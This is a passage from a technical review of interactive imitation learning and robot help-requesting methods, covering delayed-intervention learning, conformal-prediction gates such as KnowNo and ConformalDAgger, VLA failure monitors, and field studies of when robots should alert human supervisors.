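Zhu and colleagues illustrate the harm of delay with a robot vehicle that veers off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before it would crash, the recording shows how to avoid a tree from close up, but not how to steer back when the vehicle starts to drift, because the policy was still in control then. The retrained policy may therefore avoid the tree but still veer off the path.

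They measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid that has to run without falling. A program acted as the supervisor because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control. They used HG-DAgger to train a policy on each of three equally large sets of corrections, which differed in how late the supervisor took over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Attempts ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

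One remedy is to label the last steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good. *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL; Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) does this, assuming that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot's behavior is no longer good enough. If the supervisor of the drifting vehicle reacts 30 steps late and the method labels only the last five steps as bad, the start of the drift counts as good driving. If it labels 30 steps or more as bad, it may also penalize harmless driving.

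### Learning from Delayed Interventions

To find the mistake within a longer stretch, Zhu and colleagues proposed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). They assume that a supervisor adds up the robot's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance. An attentive supervisor has a low tolerance and a distracted one has a high tolerance. The method works as follows:

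1. People supervise the policy as in HG-DAgger. For each takeover, they rate the delay from 1 to 4, either right away or after all the data are in. A rating of 1 means a minor mistake, 2 a serious mistake that would end in a crash within 10 steps or a clear loss of progress, 3 an immediate danger, and 4 that the takeover came too late.
2. The program cuts the recordings into segments of w steps. It pairs segments that ended in a takeover with segments that did not.
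3. A network learns to assign a cost to each action in each state, so that the total cost of a segment agrees with these pairs.
4. The policy trains again. It learns to copy the supervisor's actions where there are any, and to choose actions with a low cost everywhere else as well.

The ratings determine which pairs of segments the program can use. Suppose one segment ended in a takeover at tolerance 3, and another ran without a takeover at tolerance 2. The first has a total cost above 3 and the second at most 2, so the first is worse. If the takeover came at tolerance 1 and the other segment ran at tolerance 3, the first total is above 1 and the second is at most 3. Either segment could be worse, so the program doesn't rank them.

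Let C₁ and C₂ be the total costs that the network assigns to two segments. The predicted probability that the first is worse is

e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂).

If the total costs of the two segments are 3 and 1, the probability that the first is worse is 0.88. Training raises this probability for pairs in which the first segment is worse. A single pair isn't enough to identify which step was the mistake. But ordinary driving occurs in many segments without a takeover, so the network can't give it a high cost without contradicting those pairs. Drifting toward the edge occurs mostly before takeovers, so the network tends to give it a higher cost. The policy then gets a signal to stay on the road, even though no supervisor demonstrated this at that point.

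The pairs show only which total cost is larger, which isn't enough to determine the individual costs well. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random disturbances to the supervisor's actions and train the network to assign each disturbed action a cost equal to the size of the disturbance. When they left out this step, 99% of drives on a simulated highway ended early.

### Results on the road and with the humanoid

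Human supervisors took part in three simulated driving tasks. On the highway, the car had to get as far as possible in 500 steps. In the other two, it had to pass through a roundabout or turn left across traffic at an intersection. A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Besides EIL and HG-DAgger, Zhu and colleagues tested preference learning, in which people directly compare pairs of recorded segments.

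| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Preference learning | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

LfDI's advantage was largest on the highway, where it could learn from more than 2,200 takeovers. EIL did much worse there than HG-DAgger, which ignores what happened before a takeover, so a wrong assumption about timing can do more harm than making none. At the intersection, LfDI completed no more drives than HG-DAgger, partly because other cars crashed and blocked the road. A smaller share of its drives ended early, but the difference is close to the spread in the results.

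Some of LfDI's advantage on the highway came from also learning from drives without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically received a rating of 4. Without that data, the distance fell to 833 and 50% of drives ended early, which is still much better than HG-DAgger.

The ratings mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the tolerance they had asked supervisors to aim for, the distance fell to 706 and 58% of drives ended early. The method therefore benefits from supervisors who can tell afterwards how late they were. Zhu and colleagues assume that people generally can, but someone who was looking away when the drift began may struggle to judge this without a replay.

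On the humanoid, with only 150 late takeovers, LfDI reached an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for preference learning and 3,344 for HG-DAgger. LfDI's lead over preference learning is well within the spread of the results. With short delays, HG-DAgger reached 4,165, so LfDI recovered about 63% of the reward that HG-DAgger lost when takeovers came late.

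## Asking when calibrated uncertainty is high: ConformalDAgger and UPS

A robot that asks for help can spare its supervisor from having to notice trouble in time, but only if its estimate of trouble has a stable meaning. A neural network's confidence score usually lacks one: movements given a confidence of 0.8 may be right 95% of the time or half the time, and retraining or a change of lighting can alter that rate. ThriftyDAgger avoids this problem by ranking states, so the user controls roughly how often the robot asks for help but not how often it goes wrong without asking. With conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to interpret a score, the user instead sets a limit on errors, and the number of requests follows from that limit.

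### From a score to a set of plausible actions

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the standard procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It needs a trained network and calibration cases, which are situations with known right answers that the network did not see in training. Suppose a network for the ring task divides its confidence among four moves: push down, lift, level and rotate. An expert has labeled nine situations with the right move, and the user accepts that the robot will overlook the right move in 20% of cases.

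1. For each calibration case, the program computes a score, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the right move. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90.
2. With n cases and an accepted error rate α, the program picks the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65.
3. In a new situation, the program keeps every move whose score would be 0.65 or less, which means every move with a confidence of at least 0.35.

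If the network gives pushing down a confidence of 0.92, only that move remains. If it gives 0.48 to pushing down, 0.40 to lifting and 0.06 to each of the others, both pushing down and lifting remain, so the robot has a reason to ask.

This works because, if all ten situations come from the same source, the new situation's score is equally likely to have any rank when added to the other nine. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right move. Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the right move its coverage. This reasoning holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

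The calibration cases and the new ones must be independent samples from the same distribution. The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the expert might have collected. With only nine cases, a particular robot's coverage could easily be 65% or 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% for a target of 90%.

### KnowNo: a planner that asks when several options remain

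Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this method in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask about an instruction. KnowNo plans the robot's next step with a large language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The language model writes several candidate steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities for the letters labeling the options serve as confidence scores. If exactly one option remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

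Each situation in a multi-step plan depends on the robot's earlier actions, so the steps are not independent samples. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole plan as one sample and score it by the lowest confidence given to any of its correct steps. A threshold low enough to include that step also includes the other correct steps.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose the right step in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose correctly in only 62%. As the theory predicts, a weaker language model led to more questions instead of more errors. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, the share of right choices stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases.

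However, the kitchen robot completed the task in only 76% of trials, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correctly chosen step. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the arm can do whatever the planner proposes and that the person always answers correctly. Labeling 400 calibration examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

### ConformalDAgger: intervals that follow the supervisor

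KnowNo picks from a short list, whereas a policy for a robot arm outputs positions on a continuous scale. Calibration cases also go out of date if the supervisor starts doing the task differently. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed ConformalDAgger for this situation. Its set of plausible actions is a box around the position that the policy predicts, and the program resizes the box during the task:

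1. The policy predicts the next position, and the box extends a distance q from it. (The program keeps a separate q for each side and each direction.)
2. If the box is larger than a threshold, the robot asks the person to act. The person may also step in without a request.
3. Whenever the person acts, the program checks whether their action lies inside the box. Let e be 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Then

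   new q = old q + (γ / p) × (e − α),

   where γ sets the size of the adjustment and p is the chance of seeing the person's action at that moment.
4. If the person doesn't act, q stays the same.
5. After a round of attempts, the policy trains again, as in DAgger.

With α at 0.1 and γ / p at 0.01, each miss adds 0.009 to q and each hit subtracts 0.001. The box stays the same size only if there are nine hits for every miss, which is the 10% error rate the user asked for. Dividing by p makes the adjustments larger when feedback is rare.

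In the long run, the share of misses approaches α even if the person's behavior changes, so the calibration cases and the new ones need not come from the same distribution. But Zhao, Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the long run, while robots work for a limited time. The guarantee also applies only to the box, not to the robot's requests for help. The researchers set the threshold for those requests by hand so that the robot would ask only a few questions at first.

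The size of the box depends on how far recent predictions were from what the person did, not on the robot's current situation, so it won't grow in response to a jam that nobody has corrected yet. If the box starts out small and nobody steps in, it never grows. ConformalDAgger therefore needs some unrequested feedback, and it requires the probability of that feedback, p, as an input. In the main experiments p was fixed at 20% per time step, and on the real robot the interface prompted the person at that rate. Actual supervisors step in more often when something looks wrong, and nobody knows their value of p beforehand.

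In simulation, a robot carried a cup to a simulated expert's preferred place over 15 rounds of two attempts each. In the fifth round, the expert switched to a different place. Under ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the time steps rose from about 20% to about 60% in that round, compared with about 30% under EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement among networks. The expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's box at most 40% of the time, and later about 20%. With EnsembleDAgger's box of three standard deviations, the maximum was 100% and the later rate was 40%. ConformalDAgger's policy also adapted to the new goal faster. LazyDAgger asked for more help than ConformalDAgger.

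ConformalDAgger performed about as well as the other methods when the expert's goal stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed. Its advantage is specific to changes in the expert's behavior. It showed little or no advantage over ensemble disagreement when the robot was in unfamiliar states.

In the hardware test, a seven-joint arm wiped a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The policy had learned from 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe. Over the next 25 attempts, a person steering with a VR controller either kept wiping straight or switched to a zigzag. With the zigzag, the robot requested more feedback under ConformalDAgger, reaching a total of about 35 time steps, while requests under EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger increased only slightly. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced a clearer zigzag than the other two methods' policies. Zhao, Simmons and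 colleagues judged this by looking at the paths and did not use a success rate.

A straight wipe presumably still cleaned the board. The robot asked because the person now wanted the job done differently. That change is useful to know about, but less urgent than a stuck ring or an impending collision.

### UPS: act, ask or request a takeover

A large box also doesn't indicate what kind of help the robot needs. If the instruction is unclear, a short answer is enough, but if the policy can't do the task, someone has to take the controls. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, designed Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS) to tell these cases apart. Before each phase of a task, such as grasping or placing, it works as follows:

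1. The policy proposes 10 ways to carry out the phase.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, generates the likely outcome of each proposal. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, for example that the robot puts the cup in the left bin.
3. A vision-language model also acts as a verifier, which estimates how well each distinct outcome fits the instruction. "None of the above" is one of the options.
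4. Conformal prediction, calibrated on whole tasks as in KnowNo, determines which options remain.

The result determines what happens next:

- If one proposal remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks a question and updates the instruction with the answer.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a takeover and learns from the correction.

KnowNo can be configured to produce a set with at least one acceptable option. UPS is designed to include every acceptable option, so that the robot asks which one the person wants instead of guessing.

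Raw estimates from a vision-language model are often overconfident. Calibration alone would compensate by keeping many options in the set, which would lead to needless questions. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean before it judges the options. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all 10 proposals use the right-hand hole. If the model estimates a 70% chance that the person is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 0.7 and "none of the above" gets 0.3. Both are above a threshold of 0.25, so both options remain and the robot asks. When the model judged the options directly, it tended to ignore the possibility of a left-handed user.

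After a person takes over, a small additional network learns the difference between the person's actions and the policy's. The program applies this correction to only half of the later proposals so that the robot keeps its earlier skills. It then recalibrates the verifier because the proposals have changed.

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on one simulated task, fitting a nut over a peg, and on two tasks with a real robot arm: putting a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. The table shows the average share of each attempt during which a person was in control, with each question counted as one time step.

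| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |
| Cup in bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block in hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |

UPS used 62% to 81% less human control time than EnsembleDAgger and 17% to 71% less than HG-DAgger. These figures count each question as a single step, which understates the human time UPS needs, because people have to turn to the robot, read the question and reply. But the figures for HG-DAgger leave out the time people spent watching.

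In the cup task, 20 of the 40 test instructions were ambiguous (for example, to move the cup to "a bin"). On these, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials, and an older method with an uncalibrated verifier succeeded in 50%. UPS reached 65% by asking questions and 80% after learning from takeovers. Each improvement is a difference of three trials, so its exact size is uncertain. Across all 40 instructions, the final success rate was 85%, equal to the coverage target. The success rate was somewhat lower on the other two tasks, where the world model predicted precise contact poorly.

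With the same number of correction recordings, HG-DAgger's final policy succeeded in only about half of the cup trials. But the underlying policy takes only images as input, so by itself it can't use the instruction to choose a bin. HG-DAgger's policy apparently ran without the verifier, so its lower success rate probably reflects the missing verifier at least as much as the quality of the corrections.

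The calibration set for each task had only 80 cases, so with a target of 85%, actual coverage usually lies between 77% and 92%. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. UPS can request help before the arm has made a mistake, but it checks only two or three times per task, so a cup that slips between checks goes unnoticed until the next check.

### Failure predictors that trigger a takeover

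Other monitors check the robot more often. Many are built for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025), for example, trains a small network to predict at each step, from a VLA's output probabilities, whether the robot needs human help. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses calibrated thresholds to decide when to give an operator control and when to return it to the policy.

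*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the broadest tests of such a monitor as a trigger for takeovers, in 15 combinations of 11 simulated tasks and three VLAs. It monitors the numbers that pass from the part of the VLA that processes images and language to the part that generates movements. It uses a statistical summary of these numbers in successful demonstrations to capture their usual patterns. The monitor's score is the portion of the current numbers that these patterns can't reproduce.

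The threshold starts at a high quantile of the largest scores in successful runs. When the score exceeds it, an expert takes over and finishes the attempt. The program then adjusts the threshold:

- If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the threshold goes down.
- If the policy would have done the same as the expert, the request probably came too early, and the threshold goes up.
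- Otherwise, the threshold stays the same.

With equal numbers of expert actions for training, TimelyDAgger's policies had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. They averaged 70%, compared with 49% for training on full demonstrations, 47% for human-gated DAgger and 52% for Diff-DAgger, which requests help when a diffusion model fits the situation poorly. However, the expert was a program, and the "human-gated" takeovers followed a fixed rule that waited for signs of failure. TimelyDAgger therefore outperformed late takeovers, but it wasn't tested against an attentive person.

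A separate experiment tested the effect of timing alone. In a drawer task where the robot had to grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose, the expert took over at one of six fixed steps. With the same number of expert actions, the trained policy succeeded 42% of the time if the expert took over immediately and 78% if the expert took over at step 80. Jiang and colleagues had found that corrections before an error taught more than corrections after one, but a takeover can also come too early, because the recording then includes many movements that the policy has already mastered.

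On a real robot that had to plug a cable into a board in a new position, TimelyDAgger again did best, followed by human-gated DAgger. This evidence is weaker because Zhao, Li and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method.

A threshold based on successful runs limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate their monitor, VLA-TuG, to meet two targets, a maximum share of successful runs with a false alarm and a minimum share of failing runs with an alarm before the failure. They also train it only on what happens before a failure, since later images show what a failed attempt looks like and are of little use for predicting one.

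When the test tasks were like those used for calibration, VLA-TuG met both targets in every run for which the procedure certified a threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21% for other monitors. That is a clear improvement, but the target is no longer guaranteed, because new tasks violate the assumption that calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. Robots are also most likely to need help on new tasks.

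### What coverage leaves out

Even when its assumptions hold, the coverage guarantee applies to all cases together, not to each kind of case. Suppose 90% of ring insertions go normally and 10% end in a jam. If the prediction set always contains the right move in normal insertions and never in jams, coverage is still 90%, even though jams are where errors matter most. Calibrating separately for jams would fix this, but only if the robot can recognize a jam and someone has collected enough examples.

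The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the decisions the robot makes without asking. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the robot acted on its own in 33% of trials, and the chosen step was wrong in 13% of all trials. If all the errors occurred when the robot didn't ask, it was wrong in 39% of those decisions. The actual figure may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

KnowNo also depends on the person answering correctly. It asked for help in 67% of the kitchen trials, so if one answer in 10 were wrong, the share of right choices could drop by almost seven percentage points. The method treats all errors the same, whether the robot puts a cup in the wrong bin or a metal bowl in the microwave. The user can choose a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but the method doesn't weigh the harm of an error against the burden of asking a question.

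In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this weighing matters. They saved the simulator's state at many points during each attempt, then restarted from those points with different responses, 128,340 times in total. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 had a point from which the robot, left alone, had at least an even chance of success. When the robot could also run a short scripted recovery, such as letting go and backing away, the number rose to 34. In the other 32 attempts, neither response would have been likely to help, however early the alarm.

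They also calculated when it pays to stop and start over after an alarm. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, G the cost saved by stopping a failing attempt, and F the cost of stopping a good one. For a monitor that catches every failure, alarms pay as long as the false-alarm rate is below

p / (1 − p) × G / F.

In the same set of attempts, p was 13.7%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a reset as equivalent to 10 typical successful attempts. Stopping a failing attempt at the very start then saved about 0.23 resets, and stopping a good one lost about 1.3, so the break-even false-alarm rate was only about 3%. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress was calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate but reached 7.25% on new attempts. It also raised its alarms late, which reduced the savings, and the overall result was worse than with no intervention. A learned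 monitor with the same 5% target raised false alarms in 26.5% of good attempts.

These numbers depend on the assumed harm from failures and false alarms. Every failure in the simulator was an attempt that ran out of time, which is about the least harmful way to fail. If stopping a failure did as much good as a false alarm does harm, because the robot might otherwise break something, the acceptable rate would rise from 3% to 16%. The experiments also didn't include a human takeover, which might rescue attempts that a fixed script can't. But better prediction doesn't guarantee better outcomes, as *Body and Soul* (2026) shows by citing work by Soddy and colleagues that predicted failures early and found that none of four interventions reliably improved success.

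An intervention can even be the most dangerous part of a task. A humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and Siemens built a monitor that alerts the operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely, according to the institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. The operator can then move the robot somewhere less risky before anyone needs to stop it.

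## Asking only when help is likely to help: a field robot and its operators

Even when a robot correctly predicts that it will fail, calling its supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may be unable to prevent the failure. Most of the gates described so far estimate how unfamiliar, uncertain or risky a situation is, on the assumption that help will improve it. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), from the Australian science agency CSIRO and Monash University, dropped that assumption in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Their robot explores unknown ground, where it may get stuck in a narrow passage or keep driving over places it has already seen. A remote supervisor follows it on a map and can place waypoints for it to drive to. The researchers trained the robot to ask only when a waypoint is likely to help it make progress.

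### Two predictions and one decision

At each moment the robot either continues exploring or sends an alert. An alert doesn't hand over control, and the supervisor can ignore it. A neural network makes the choice from the robot's recent speed, changes of position and newly explored area, the time since the last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. It has three kinds of output:

- **Autonomous progress**, from 0 to 1, predicts how well the robot will explore if left alone.
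- **Helpfulness**, from 0 to 1, predicts how well it will explore after the supervisor steps in.
- **Two Q-values** estimate the total future reward of continuing and of sending an alert. The robot chooses the option with the higher value.

The two predictions affect the decision only indirectly. All the outputs share the network's inner layers, so training the network to make the predictions also improves the information it uses to calculate the Q-values.

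The researchers took the correct answers for both predictions from recordings. For autonomous progress, they used only stretches in which the robot was not following a person's waypoint. They measured helpfulness by how much the explored area grew after an intervention. Progress after a waypoint therefore counts as helpfulness even if the robot was about to free itself anyway. The benefit of help is the difference between the two predictions, much as the value of an interruption depends on how much it changes the chance of failure.

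The reward for each step depends on what follows:

- If the robot continues, it earns +1 when the explored area grows and −1 when it doesn't.
- If it sends an alert, the supervisor responds and the area grows by d square meters, it earns 1 + 10 / (1 + e^−d). If the area doesn't grow, it earns −1.
- If it sends an alert and nobody responds, it earns −1 when it makes progress anyway and +1 when it stays stuck.

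A gain of 1 square meter after help earns 8.3 points, 5 square meters earn 10.9 and 50 earn 11, so the reward hardly distinguishes a good waypoint from an excellent one. It also subtracts nothing for interrupting the supervisor. If a robot that is exploring smoothly sends an alert anyway, and continues just as smoothly after the supervisor places a waypoint, it earns at least 6 points, compared with 1 for continuing without asking. The robot loses points for a needless alert only if the supervisor ignores it.

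The training method may keep the robot from exploiting this. The researchers used offline reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from existing recordings and never tries out alerts on people. They had 134 simulated episodes, based on the earlier 27-person tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues. To add variety, they also generated interventions with a program that imitates that study's participants. Supervisors had mostly stepped in when the robot was in trouble, so the recordings contain little evidence about help on easy ground. A network can easily overestimate the value of actions that are rare in its training data. Conservative Q-learning, the method the researchers chose, lowers those estimates, which should discourage alerts where people seldom stepped in.

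### Novice and expert supervisors in simulation

The researchers compared their policy with three other rules on new maps:

- The **threshold rule** sends an alert if the robot has moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds, or if the explored area hasn't grown for 10 seconds.
- The **score rule** uses the same two predictions and sends an alert when autonomous progress is below 0.2 and helpfulness is above 0.2.
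- The **bandit rule** learns from the same recordings and rewards which option pays best immediately, with a bonus for options it is unsure about. It ignores later consequences.

Simulated supervisors responded immediately to every alert. They placed waypoints as experts would in 50 runs and as novices would in another 50. The table gives average areas in square meters. "After an alert" means the area explored in the following 10 seconds. The fourth row shows results for a version of the new policy trained without the two predictions.

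| Rule | Total area, experts | After an alert, experts | Total area, novices | After an alert, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 | 7.1 | 190 | 5.3 |
| Score | 219 | 9.4 | 205 | 6.9 |
| Bandit | 224 | 9.9 | 206 | 8.0 |
| Q-values only | 220 | 10.5 | 199 | 6.7 |
| Full policy | 232 | 15.0 | 217 | 12.0 |

The reported area per alert implies that the full policy also interrupted far less than the threshold rule, with about 11 alerts per run for experts and 13 for novices, compared with about 24 and 40. Part of this advantage may arise because the simulated supervisors came from the same program that had supplied some of the training data. The score and bandit rules shared that benefit, and their results are much closer to those of the full policy.

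Looking ahead did not increase the explored area by itself, since the version that used only Q-values explored slightly less than the bandit rule. The gain came from the predictions, and with novices mainly from the prediction of autonomous progress. Adding that prediction alone raised the total area from 199 to 216 square meters, while adding the helpfulness prediction alone raised it to 204. The helpfulness prediction contributed more to what the robot achieved right after an alert.

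To measure the effect of help, the researchers picked 40 situations at random and ran each twice, once with a simulated intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This rules out the possibility that the robot was recovering by itself after most interventions. It doesn't show that the policy picks the right moments, because if help added 7.7 square meters everywhere, there would be no reason to be selective. A stricter test would compare the benefit of help in situations where the robot sends an alert with the benefit where it doesn't.

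### Twenty people and a four-legged robot

The physical study used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an outdoor area. Twenty people, most of them novices, each supervised it for three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the threshold rule and one with the learned policy. Throughout each session they also had to accept or reject objects the robot had detected, based on a picture and a label.

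| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Perceived usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

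The differences in area, alerts and workload were statistically significant. Those in recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness were not.

Multiplying the number of alerts by the success rate gives about 8 successful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session with the threshold rule, and about 7 and 4 with the learned policy. The learned policy therefore mostly cut unsuccessful alerts. The robot also explored 82 square meters more with the learned policy, even though successful alerts were no more frequent. Each successful alert may have helped more, or people may have given better help without being asked. The success rate slightly favors a policy that asks less often, because an alert counts as successful if progress follows before the next alert, and rarer alerts leave more time for that.

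People rated the two kinds of alerts as almost equally useful, even though about half of one kind brought no benefit. They also trusted the robot slightly more with the threshold rule, but the difference may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the rule's alerts matched what people could see, such as a robot standing still. Supervisors' ratings may therefore be a poor way to judge which policy helps them more.

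The physical study compared the learned policy with only one other automatic method, the threshold rule. In simulation, the bandit rule came within about 5% of the learned policy's total area, so a simpler learned rule might have achieved most of the gain with Spot as well.

### How an interruption can reduce workload

People found the session without alerts the most demanding, even though it had no interruptions. Their workload score was 12 points higher than with the learned policy. It was also about 8 points higher than with the threshold rule, which interrupted them every 35 seconds on average, although the researchers report no separate test of that difference. Participants said they struggled to divide their attention between the robot and the objects, and that alerts relieved them of constant checking. The review *Neuroergonomics* notes the same effect in transportation and health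 care, where automation can add to people's workload because someone has to monitor it.

Part of the drop may come from the robot exploring more, because NASA-TLX also asks people how well they think they performed. The study didn't measure how well people checked objects, which would have shown directly whether the alerts freed their attention. ThriftyDAgger's study did measure how well people played a card game as their other task, but nobody played the game in its only condition without alerts.

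A field experiment seems to contradict the finding. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), two expert supervisors ran 12 half-hour missions in which three or four robots searched an outdoor course for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins. The supervisors could step in whenever they liked in half of the missions, and could only confirm what the robots found in the other half. The supervisors rated mental demand, time pressure and effort lower when they could not step in.

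But in those missions the supervisors didn't need to notice trouble, and safety staff followed every robot. One supervisor said this was less stressful, because there was no risk of making bad decisions, but more frustrating. Spot's supervisors in the session without alerts, by contrast, had to work out when to step in while doing something else. Watching seems to be hard mainly for people who have to spot those moments, and an alert relieves them of part of that responsibility.

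Alerts could matter more over a full working day than in a 10-minute session. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a monotonous task in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes. But relying on alerts is also risky. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who monitor very reliable automation tend to overtrust it. A supervisor who has stopped watching will miss any failure that doesn't trigger an alert, and the Spot study didn't count such failures.

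### When help achieves nothing or does damage

Robinson and colleagues modeled their missions on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots that search tunnels and caves. The robots found 90 of 96 objects with help and 81 without it, and they covered 11% more ground with help. Most of the difference in objects found comes from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle created a narrow passage. The robots found 7 objects there alone and 14 with a supervisor who could guide them through. In the other five pairs combined, they found 76 objects with help and 72 or 74 without, depending on whether two late finds count.

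Speed varied in the same way. In one pair of missions, the robots found 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner with help, but in another they found all 16 about four minutes sooner without it. A supervisor who had stepped in only at the narrow passage would have provided most of the benefit with a small part of the effort. A policy that predicts the value of help is most useful in situations like this, provided it identifies the passage as a place where a person can do better.

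Helping also delayed the supervisors' other work. When they could step in, they took 103 seconds on average to look at a robot's find and another 101 to submit it, compared with 68 and 31 seconds when confirming finds was their only job. Practice may explain part of the gap, since each supervisor ran a course with help first and then repeated it without help. But one supervisor said that steering a robot by joystick left no attention for anything else, including the other robots.

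One supervisor had given the robots "a couple of hints" and afterwards doubted that they had needed them. Robinson and colleagues also analyzed four earlier hour-long runs in caves, in which supervisors steered robots for less than nine minutes in total. Their directions led to two additional finds, but all four runs ended with the same score.

In another cave run, the supervisors took over because they lacked confidence in the robots' own navigation, and this caused the robots to roll over and break some of their hardware. The supervisors each had experience of about 100 runs. After watching the missions in which they couldn't intervene, they said they trusted the robots more and would step in less often.

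Less experienced supervisors may not know how good their help is. In the 27-person tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that experienced people pointed the robot away from the place where it had failed, while others often gave it a direction that led to detours. On one map, novices and people with moderate experience sent it into the narrow tunnel that was causing the trouble. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced people at 6.8, while those with moderate experience gave 4.2. Only 19 people answered the question, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a robot that relied on supervisors' confidence would have rated novices about as highly as experienced people. This is a good reason to judge help by how much ground the robot covers afterwards.

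Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to decide when to step in. This preference was strongest among novices, whose own interventions had made no significant difference.

### Whether anyone will respond

Even when help would work, a robot benefits only if someone gives it. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, studied how people respond to a robot's requests in a virtual office, where 140 people went from room to room servicing computers. From time to time, a mail robot asked them to lead it to a room. People ignored 45% of the 1,260 requests, declined 21% and helped correctly with 29%. In most of the remaining cases they gave wrong or accidental help.

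From these data, Nanavati and colleagues fitted a formula for the chance that a person helps:

1 / (1 + e^−f), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here b is how busy the person is, measured as the shortest possible time to reach the next job divided by the time available. The variable ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help, and h is the person's general helpfulness, which is 0 for an average person.

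Someone with no deadline has a b of 0 and helps about half the time, however often the robot has asked. When b is one seventh, a person has barely enough time to help and still finish the job. The chance that they help is then 24% if the robot asked in one of the last five encounters and 11% if it asked in all five. Differences between people matter even more. When an average person has a 24% chance of helping, the chance is 78% for someone one standard deviation more helpful and 3% for someone one standard deviation less helpful.

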